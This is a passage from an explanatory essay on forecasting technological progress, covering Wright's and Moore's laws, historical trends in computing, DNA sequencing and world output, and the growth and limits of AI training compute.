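Lafond and colleagues compared whole distributions of forecast errors for 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. They gave Wright's law an advantage by using the actual figures for future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. It was still only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, mostly for forecasts furthest into the future, where there are few to compare. The errors under Wright's law were also consistent with the distribution they had derived for it.

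The two laws would give different forecasts if the growth rate of production changed. If solar's total production grew at 0.16 a year instead of 0.32, the rate of price decline would fall from 0.12 to 0.06 under Wright's law but stay at 0.12 under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to test which law is right. Some evidence for Moore's law comes from a 2016 study by Magee and colleagues, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (Coccia, 2019), which examined record performances in 28 technical fields and judged Moore's law the more fundamental of the two. Causation may also run from cost to production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

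Forecasts of AI progress face the same difficulty. Training compute has grown roughly exponentially for years, so capability trends based on time and those based on compute fit past data about equally well. The two would give different forecasts if developers had to expand compute more slowly.

### Information technology over a century

The hindcasts cover a few decades at most for nearly every product. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six much longer series, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. The series measure data storage, data transmission and calculating speed, each in physical terms and per dollar. The storage series runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. The researchers kept only the data points that set a new record.

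They fitted a curve that includes constant exponential growth as a special case:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential with growth rate β. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.69 × |λ| years every year until it reaches zero at a finite date. The illustrative curve in the first section, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last, is in this family, with λ = −0.15. Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant rate in all six series because the estimate of λ was negative and its 95% interval excluded zero.

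They could not tell which kind of change had taken place. Two straight lines with a break between them also fitted significantly better than a single line in all six series. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the broken line did better than the smooth accelerating curve in five of the six, but the differences were too small to rank the two. A double exponential, the milder superexponential curve from the first section, scored slightly worse. The estimated dates at which the smooth curves would become infinite were too uncertain to be useful.

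The early history of computing shows why it is hard to settle whether technologies improve at a constant rate. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, counted a thousandfold gain in speed over manual calculation from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, so the doubling time fell from about four years to two. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found perhaps a tenfold gain in the whole century before World War II, then growth averaging 55% a year. Moravec's figures look like a steady acceleration, while Nordhaus's look like a single jump in the growth rate. They disagree mostly about the period before the war, for which data are sparse.

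The rejection itself should also be treated with caution. The model allows departures from the curve to last for some time but assumes that they eventually fade. Permanent shocks can bend a series even when its average growth rate is constant, and the test may count that bend as acceleration. All six series bend upward, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they aren't all independent. For instance, the data on calculating speed and calculating speed per dollar come from many of the same machines.

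The results are compatible with the hindcasts because a rate that changes slowly over a century can look constant over 20 or 30 years. Nagy and colleagues concluded in 2013 that Moore's law is probably a reasonable approximation only over short spans.

### What a stable rate means here

In Farmer and Lafond's model, the average rate is constant but progress varies from period to period. Solar modules have an average rate of 0.10 and a typical yearly shock of 0.15, so prices rise in an ordinary bad year. The shocks also don't cancel out quickly. With θ at 0.63, the rate measured over a full decade would lie between 0.04 and 0.16 about two-thirds of the time, even though the underlying rate never changed. An observer could easily find one decade four times as fast as another and conclude that the trend had broken.

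The random walk model does not assume that a price will return to its old trend line. For example, the cost per gigabyte of hard drives had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes how prices rose, then stayed comparatively flat. A forecaster who expected a return to the old line would have predicted a rapid fall, while one using the random walk would have started again from the new, higher price. The random walk was more accurate on average in Farmer and Lafond's data, especially for short-range forecasts.

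The flat prices after the floods might also have been the start of a slower rate, and no one could have distinguished that from a temporary disruption with only a few years of data. Memory chips (DRAM), which are in the hindcast samples along with hard drives, did improve more slowly over a longer period. Their capacity went from quadrupling every three years to doubling only once between 2006 and 2010.

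### How far the results carry over to AI

The samples favour technologies that kept improving. Nagy and colleagues included a product only if someone had published at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, which is less likely for a product that failed early. Farmer and Lafond then removed the 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, using each one's whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Extrapolation does worst on a product that improves for six years and then stalls for twenty, but such a product might well have failed this test and been removed. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated the analysis on random halves of the sample, but a random half has the same bias as the whole. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their own sample, taken from published examples, probably has a "strong sample bias".

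The sample also has limited variety, since 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so those records stop just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the chemical industry's main raw material.

Most of the series measure cost, while AI forecasts usually concern capability. Farmer and Lafond did not correct for improvements in quality, although a television, unlike a watt of solar capacity, changes over the years. This problem is harder for measures of AI capability, because the tasks and benchmarks themselves change as models improve. The closest historical counterparts to capability are the physical series for storage, transmission and calculating speed, which did not improve at a constant rate over the long run.

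None of these technologies did a substantial share of its own research. Cheaper polystyrene did not help chemists find a better way to make it. Computers came closest, because engineers used them to design new chips, but people still directed the work. The hindcasts therefore contain almost no information about what happens to a growth rate once a technology begins to automate its own development.

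The results for past technologies are more useful for judging how wide a forecast's range should be when the record is short. A time horizon that doubles every seven months has a growth rate of 1.19 a year, faster than any of the 53 technologies. If the relation between growth rates and shocks extended that far, the typical yearly shock would be 0.92, or 1.3 doublings. With θ at 0.63, a five-year forecast based on five yearly changes would then be 8.6 doublings, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. This is a large extrapolation from costs to capability, and the shocks in AI may well be smaller. Forecasters can estimate them directly from the AI series, but five or six years contain very few shocks to measure.

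## Long histories in which the growth rate changed

Some individual technologies have records long enough to show when their growth rate changed and, in a few cases, why. Forecasters can also use these records to test whether anyone could have predicted the change from the information available at the time.

### Components on a chip

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*. Each point was the number of components on a chip at which the cost per component was lowest, and this number had doubled roughly every year. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975. Moore called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for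 it to change much within ten years (reprinted in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*).

The line held. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then split the increase since 1959 into three factors:

| Source of the increase | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100 | 6.7 |
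| All three together | about 65,000 | 16 |

Cleverness meant using less of the chip's surface for wiring and insulation. A new type of memory chip already came close to the maximum density, so Moore expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. He saw no obstacle to larger chips and finer lines for some years. Those two factors alone would have given 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

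He was able to forecast this before the slowdown, while the plotted total was still a straight line, because he knew what made up the trend and that one part was nearly used up.

Our World in Data finds that transistor counts have doubled about every two years for more than 50 years, which dates the slower rate to the early 1970s. Moore reported yearly doubling up to 1975, but for the most complex chips of any kind, including memory, so the date of the slowdown depends partly on which chips are included. Mollick (2006) contrasts the performance of Moore's law with its reputation as "the only stable ruler" in a fast-changing industry.

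### The research behind a steady rate

A doubling time of two years is a growth rate of 0.35 a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much research it took to sustain that rate from 1971 to 2014. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold, or by about 6.8% a year. They write growth as a product:

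growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If chip density grows at a constant rate while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, research productivity must fall to an eighteenth of its initial level. If productivity had stayed constant instead, chip density would have been doubling about every 40 days by 2014.

The size of the increase depends on which spending counts as chip research. Other industry-wide measures give factors from 8 to 26. Counting only Intel's spending gives a factor of 347, but this mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it was tiny in 1971. Bloom and colleagues assumed that chip density grew at a constant rate instead of estimating the rate, and they note that any slowdown would mean research productivity fell even more. They found a similar pattern in farming, where research on seeds for four major crops grew by factors of 6 to 23 from 1969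 to 2009 while growth in yields was roughly stable or declining.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating constant exponential growth as the natural expectation. Chips had become about 32 million times denser, so the latest doubling added far more components than a doubling in 1970 did, and its need for more researchers is unsurprising. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it doesn't change the practical result that the trend was straight on a logarithmic plot because the industry kept expanding its research.

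If the number of researchers had stopped growing in 1971, chip density would have doubled more slowly, but how much more slowly depends on why research productivity fell. If productivity fell only because chips became denser, the 18-fold figure implies that it halved with about every five doublings of density. The doubling time would then have lengthened from two years to four within about 15 years. Bloom and colleagues also suggest that the rapid expansion of research may itself have lowered productivity, in which case the slowdown would have been milder.

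### Speed and cost of computing

More transistors do not always make a faster computer. For decades, a relation called Dennard scaling linked transistor counts to speed. A chip's power consumption depended on its area, so manufacturers could double the number of transistors without using more power. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, date the end of this relation to about 2004. Power and heat then stopped manufacturers from raising clock speeds (the number of steps a chip takes each second), so they put several processor cores on each chip instead. Extra cores help with many tasks at once but do much less for a single task.

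Coyle and Hampton measured both kinds of performance with standard industry tests. Speed on a single task improved more slowly after about 2005, while the number of tasks completed in a given time kept growing at its earlier pace until about 2015. They then matched the results to prices. The table converts their results to natural logarithms per year and adds graphics processors, the chips that developers use for machine learning.

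| Quantity | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in transistors per chip | about 0.35 | about 0.35 | about 0.35 |
| Fall in cost, many tasks at once | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Fall in cost, single task | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Fall in cost, graphics processors | – | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The cost rows for ordinary processors are for whole-number arithmetic, and the graphics series starts in 2006. A forecaster in 2004 who extended the transistor count would have been right about transistors for the next 18 years but far too optimistic about the cost of computing. In their summary, Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s and no earlier, but their regressions show that the cost of running many tasks was already falling much more slowly after 2005. For single tasks, the change at 2005 was not statistically significant. The exact dates mean little, because Coyle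 and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 as the possible breaks in advance.

Over a longer period the rate has risen as well as fallen. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) revised his earlier series and used data on 235 devices to estimate the cost of computation from 1850 to 2006. A statistical test placed the main break in 1944, although it could not distinguish that year from its neighbours. Before the break, the inflation-adjusted cost fell by less than 1% a year. Afterwards, the rate of decline was 0.45 a year for a decade. It slowed gradually to 0.22 between 1975 and 1985, then rose to 0.74 and later fell to 0.61. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period, which falls just short of statistical significance in his regression, but the acceleration in 1985 is highly significant. Transistor counts on processors doubled every two years during both the slow period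 and the acceleration.

The break in the 1940s came as relays and vacuum tubes replaced mechanical parts. Nordhaus's measure also changed then, from the time needed to add numbers to broader formulas. The change of measure probably did not create the break, because his index and addition time alone grew at nearly the same pace from 1900 to 1978. Estimates for machines before 1945 can differ by a factor of three, but this is small next to the millionfold gains that followed. A forecaster in 1940 would have had almost no trend to extend, and could have expected the change only by knowing about electronics.

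### DNA sequencing

Carl Shulman, commenting around 2011 on the forum post *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential?*, noted that gains in serial computing speed had fallen off within the previous five years while genomics had taken off, both abruptly. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has recorded the change in genomics in its series on the cost of sequencing a human genome. The table's figures all originate in NHGRI's data. The rounded figures for 2001, 2007 and 2013 are from *Historical Perspective, Development and Applications of Next-Generation Sequencing in Plant Virology*, the 2016 figure is from the American technology think tank ITIF (2018), and the 2022 figure is from DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*.

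| Period | Cost per genome | Rate of decline per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | $100 million to $10 million | 0.38 | 1.8 years |
| 2007–2013 | $10 million to $8,000 | 1.19 | 7 months |
| 2013–2016 | $8,000 to $1,500 | 0.56 | 15 months |
| 2016–2022 | $1,500 to $500 | 0.18 | 3.8 years |

The steep fall began in January 2008, when the sequencing centres switched from the older Sanger method to machines that read many fragments in parallel. The sequencing cost halved every seven months from 2007 to 2013, which happens to match METR's original doubling time for AI time horizons. It halved less than twice in the six years after 2016.

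Extrapolating sequencing costs would have produced large errors in both directions. Extending the 2001–2007 rate gives $1 million per genome in 2013, which is 125 times too high. Extending the 2007–2013 rate gives 18 cents in 2022, which is almost 3,000 times too low. Some forecasters at the time did expect the faster decline to continue. Physics Today (2010) reported that costs seemed to be falling tenfold a year, and quoted a prediction of a $1,000 genome within a couple of years. Six years later the cost was still $1,500. *Sequencing the Connectome*, a 2012 paper on mapping the brain's wiring, acknowledged that the pace could not last indefinitely but said another hundredfold fall in the next few years would be unsurprising. It also overstated the pace as a 15-fold improvement per year, by spreading a thousandfold fall over two and a half years. The dates it gave, January 2008 and July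 2011, are three and a half years apart, which makes the improvement about 7-fold per year.

The break is real, although what the series measures also changed. NHGRI explains that the figures since 2008 are for re-sequencing, which uses an existing human genome as a guide and so takes less data than assembling a genome from nothing. But the new machines read shorter fragments, so NHGRI assumes they must cover each genome 30 times instead of 6. The cost of raw sequence, which involves neither assumption, fell from $700 per million bases in 2007 to less than 10 cents in 2013, a factor of more than 7,000. Dividing by five for the extra coverage gives about 1,400, close to the 1,250-fold fall in the table. The series leaves out the cost of developing the machines and most of the cost of analysing the data.

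The cost curve up to 2007 showed no sign of the coming fall. Someone who knew about the new machines could have expected a large drop once the centres adopted them, but its size would have been much harder to predict.

### World output since prehistory

The longest series is gross world product, the value of everything the world's economy produces in a year. Economists have estimated it back to the Stone Age. Its growth rate has risen enormously since then, but they disagree about whether it rose in a few jumps or continuously.

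Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, argued for jumps. His simplest model adds up several constant exponentials:

y = a1·exp(g1·t) + a2·exp(g2·t) + …

Each term represents a way of life. A faster one starts out too small to notice, then overtakes the rest, and total growth approaches its rate. His preferred version replaces the plain sum of two terms, x and z, with (x^c + z^c)^(1/c), where a large c makes the transition sharp and a c near zero makes it gradual. With three terms, it gives these doubling times:

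| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest term |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson fitted this model to 54 data points covering two million years, with an average error of 1.7%. The best hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, had an average error of 10%. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three, so some of its better fit comes from flexibility. He also refitted the models using only data up to 1900. A plain sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted only 22-fold.

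If another transition resembled the earlier ones, the world economy would begin doubling every one to two weeks, or within days according to a later version of Hanson's paper. This inference is very weak because it treats two or three past transitions as a sample for predicting the next. The predicted dates are also unstable, since one method put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson was writing, and another put it in 2067 or 2075.

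Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled a continuous rise instead. In his model the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

where s sets the overall pace, δ is a constant rate of decay or gain, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, growth is an ordinary exponential. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster. Without δ and the shocks, the solution is

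y = (sB(t* − t))^(−1/B)

which becomes infinite at the date t*. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BC, is B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy then takes 32% less time than the last, a much stronger acceleration than the 10% in the earlier illustrations. The shocks turn the single curve into a distribution of possible histories. Most of the actual data fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of that distribution, and the median date of infinite output is 2047.

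Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the model omits something that would matter at high growth rates, such as natural resources, and that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

Both models depend on very poor ancient data. Roodman criticises two population figures that Hanson used for the period before 10,000 BC. One comes from genetic evidence about the breeding group from which modern humans descend, and that group could have been far smaller than the total population. The other appears to contain an arithmetic error, since the stated density and area imply 9.65 million people instead of half a million. Roodman had no ancient income records for his own series, so he assumed a subsistence income in 10,000 BC and let income rise in proportion to population between the dates with estimates. He therefore derived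 his output figures for most of the period from population data and an assumption about income.

Errors of this kind seem to matter less than one might expect. When Roodman shifted the figures down or up, by a factor of 2.7 for the oldest and almost nothing for the newest, the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. The starting date of the data matters much more. When the data go back to one million BC, the model gives human society a 98% chance of never taking off.

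The more serious objection concerns recent growth, for which the data are good. The growth rate of a sum of growing exponentials can only rise, and Roodman's equation also implies acceleration once the economy is large. But world output has grown more slowly since 1960 than his model predicts, and the gap widens in the later decades. If shocks are ignored, his model's projection of infinite output in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, whereas the economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.6% a year. Hanson's preferred model, which has a 6.3-year doubling time for industry, also implied faster growth to come.

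The slowdown is clearest in population growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked.

A change in family size may explain why growth stopped accelerating. Through most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas and more output. Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth argues that this loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer societies began having fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* says that in the most plausible models, each new idea takes more effort than the last. Such models can produce accelerating growth while the loop operates and steady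 growth when population rises at a constant rate. In principle, a forecaster in 1960 could have noticed falling birth rates in rich countries and doubted that growth would keep following the hyperbola. A later section considers whether AI systems could restore the loop by doing the work of researchers.

Some economists doubt that modern growth is exponential even between breaks. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, so its growth rate gradually falls. These amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that professional forecasts also fit additive growth better than exponential growth. On a logarithmic plot, this history would look like a line that flattens for decades and then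 steepens at each break.

### Successive S-curves

Several of these histories consist of technologies that rose, matured and gave way to others. Each one may follow an S-curve, yet together they can produce a nearly constant exponential. Suppose a new technology arrives every T years and eventually multiplies performance by exp(h). The logarithm of performance is then a sum of logistic curves:

ln y = the sum over k of h/(1 + exp(−(t − kT)/w))

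where k numbers the technologies, kT is the date at which technology k has delivered half its logarithmic gain, and w sets how gradual each curve is. Every T years add h to the logarithm, so the average growth rate is h/T.

If each technology brings a thousandfold gain and a new one arrives every ten years, the average growth rate is 0.69 a year, a doubling every year. Growth is smoother when successive technologies overlap more. If each takes about 13 years to go from 10% to 90% of its gain on a log scale, the growth rate stays within about 6% of the average. If each takes only about four years, the rate swings between 0.09 and 1.7 a year, and the plot looks like a staircase. DNA sequencing resembles this second case. Computing technologies overlapped more. In Nordhaus's list of seven stages, vacuum tubes were in use from 1942 to 1961, transistors from 1956 to 1979, and microprocessors from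 1971. Computing's growth rate still varied about threefold after World War II.

The arrival of new curves also needs explaining. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) shows that a constant number of new goods per year can produce steady economic growth if each good's price and quantity follow a typical pattern after its introduction. Bloom and colleagues considered the possibility that research gets harder within each product line while new lines keep the whole economy growing. Their American data don't support a constant supply of new lines from constant effort, because research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth was stable or falling. A new technology can also improve more slowly than the one it replaces. Graphics processors kept the cost of computing falling after 2005, but more slowly than the cost of running many tasks on ordinary processors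 had fallen before.

Suppose no successor arrives. In the smooth version of the example, the growth rate five years before the last technology's midpoint is only 3% lower than it would be if a successor were coming. The rate is still 0.65 a year at the midpoint, then drops to 0.32 after five years and 0.08 after ten. Performance never rises more than about 40-fold above its level at the midpoint, whereas with successors it would have risen a thousandfold every decade. The past trend gives almost no warning of the slowdown, so a forecaster has to look directly for the next technology and judge how large its gain could be and how soon it will be ready.

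## Growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency

The two main inputs to AI progress, training compute and better algorithms, can help explain why it might speed up or slow down. Compute is easier to track, but published estimates of its growth since 2012 still range from less than 2-fold to more than 11-fold a year.

### Estimates of training compute since 2018

The high figure comes from Amodei and Hernandez (2018) in *AI and compute*, an OpenAI analysis. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or 11.5-fold growth a year. The 300,000-fold increase mentioned in the first section is part of the same trend, measured from AlexNet, an image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go. The trend rested on only 15 systems. The selection rule, reproduced by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI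 forecasting, required each result to be fairly well known, to use a lot of compute for its time and to come with enough information to estimate that compute.

The trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months ended almost as soon as it was published. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. In 2021, the analyst Alex Lyzhov concluded that the doubling time had lengthened to more than two years. Extending the 3.4-month doubling time from AlphaGo Zero to Google's Gemini Ultra, released six years later, overestimates Gemini Ultra's compute by a factor of roughly 10,000.

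Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected a much larger sample of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months (95% interval 17 to 29), close to the pace of Moore's law. From 2010 it doubled about every 6 months (4 to 9). In late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared that used about 100 times as much compute as the rest, and compute in this group doubled every 10 months (8 to 17). Sevilla and colleagues picked out this group by eye and then chose a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice, so they were not confident that it is a separate trend. Moving the threshold made little difference to the group's doubling time.

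They could also explain why their result differed from the earlier one. When they restricted their own data to the period from AlexNet to the end of 2017, compute doubled every 3.7 months, nearly the 2018 figure. From then until early 2022, it doubled every 4.5 months. Over the whole period, however, it doubled every 5.7 months, more slowly than in either part, because the second trend line starts about 20 times lower than the first one ends. The AlphaGo systems had raised the end of the first line, and the models that followed were mostly smaller. Part of the apparent growth in the 2018 result was therefore a one-off jump by a few very expensive projects.

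By May 2024 Epoch AI had about three times as many compute estimates, and it recommended a growth rate of 4- to 5-fold a year. Compute for notable models, a category that includes highly cited and widely used ones, had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). In the same database, compute for notable language models had grown 9.5-fold a year since 2017, because these models started small and were catching up with the largest models of other kinds. They caught up around mid-2020, and compute for the ten largest language models then grew about 5-fold a year.

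Epoch AI also tested whether the growth rate had changed by comparing a constant exponential with a hyperbola and with an exponential whose rate shifts at some point. For notable models, neither alternative fit reliably better. For models that ranked in the top ten by compute at release, the exponential with a shift fit much better, with growth slowing to 4.2-fold a year around 2018. Including two AlphaGo systems in the sample lowers the later rate to 3.3-fold. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that developers could at first expand quickly on small, existing clusters of chips, but needed large dedicated clusters for training runs beyond about 10^22 operations.

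| Source | Period | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 2012–2018 | 15 large, well-known systems | 11.5-fold | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2010 | Milestone systems | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | Milestone systems, without the largest | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2015–2022 | Largest systems only | 2.3-fold | 9.9 months |
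| Epoch AI | 2010–2024 | Notable models | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | 2018–2024 | Top ten, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |

The choice of sample affects the estimated growth rate more than the statistical error within any one sample does. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI estimates growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models (2.7 to 3.8) and 6.9-fold for the top ten (5.9 to 8.0), and the two intervals don't overlap. A forecaster starting from GPT-3 in mid-2020 would have predicted about 2 × 10^25 operations for the largest model of late 2023 at the lower rate and about 3 × 10^26 at the higher, a 15-fold difference after three and a half years. Gemini Ultra used an estimated 5 × 10^25, which is between the two predictions.

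### The rate in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4-fold to 6-fold), doubling every 5.2 months. This estimate has barely changed since 2024.

Direct evidence is much scarcer for the last two years. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was therefore 4.3-fold a year, in line with the trend. At 5-fold a year from there, the largest run would have reached about 4 × 10^27 operations by November 2026. Leading developers rarely publish enough to check this, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on their closed models are limited after early 2025.

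Indirect measures suggest that growth has stayed fast. Based on the data centre power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute rose from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about 4-fold a year, though the total includes chips that serve customers and run experiments. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year.

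The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

A single large model can still give a misleading impression of acceleration, as AlphaGo Zero did. Todd considers this possibility for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it may be about five times larger. Todd argues that if Anthropic raised training compute by an unusual amount, the model brought later progress forward, and Anthropic couldn't repeat the increase at the same pace.

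### Spending, chips and training time

Training compute equals the money spent on a training run multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI's current figures, spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured 5-fold. On a log scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of this growth (1.25 a year, compared with 0.40 from better chips). If spending stopped rising, compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months.

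Neither chip performance per dollar nor spending has grown at a perfectly steady rate. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. For spending, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found slower growth over a longer period, at 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1).

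A developer can use more computing power by using more chips or by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI separated these two sources of growth for top-ten models since 2018. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Part | Growth per year | Range | Share of the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
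| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

Multiplying the three components' growth rates gives 3.6-fold growth, somewhat below the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models are missing data for at least one component.

Training time can't keep growing for long. A developer who aims to release a model on a fixed date can start training early and run for longer, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. If a run lasts T years and chips and algorithms together improve at rate g, the effective compute available by the release date is proportional to

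T·exp(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, g is 1.40 and the best length is 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a range of 6 to 14 months. A longer run would produce a worse model than a shorter run that started later. Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

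Once training time stops growing, the measured growth in compute falls from 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold a year, and the doubling time lengthens from 5.8 months to 8.3. To keep the old pace, developers would have to increase the number of chips about 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. They could do this for a while, and total compute would still follow a straight line on a logarithmic plot even though the sources of growth had changed. But nothing ensures that faster growth in one component will exactly offset slower growth in another. Moore predicted the 1975 slowdown in chips by breaking growth into its components in the same way.

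### Limits on further growth

Leading developers have been able to expand faster than the chip supply because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they have a 20% share and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow no faster than the chip supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited chip production in 2025.

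Chip supply depends on capital. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that five of them would invest more in the third quarter than the cash their operations generated, so further increases would have to come from borrowing, reserves or new investors. Epoch AI calculates that once leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, growth of 4-fold a year would require annual investment to more than double each year, even with better chips. If investment doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI were already accelerating economic growth dramatically.

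Power imposes a similar limit. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, after tripling in each of the two previous years. Five more years of tripling would take it to about 460 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, one gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes, so this would be enough for about three times as many homes as the United States has. OpenAI itself expects slower growth, to a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts at the end of that year would mean growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so for now power is more a planning problem than a barrier.

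The estimates for data are less certain. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion word fragments of high-quality text and that developers will exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. At 20 fragments per parameter, the ratio for the example model in the first section, a single pass through all this text would take about 3 × 10^28 operations. If training compute grew 5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach this amount around the start of 2028. Developers can go beyond this amount by repeating text, adding images and video, or training on text that AI systems generate.

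Epoch AI's publications differ in emphasis. *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extended the trends in compute, power and data to the end of the decade. According to Epoch AI (2026), the report found that each potential bottleneck is probably surmountable. The essay from May 2026 calls the growth of compute unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Both could be right if the trend lasts until about 2030 and then slows. Extending 5-fold growth well into the 2030s, as a constant exponential would, is hard to defend without also assuming an enormous expansion of the economy.

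### Algorithmic efficiency

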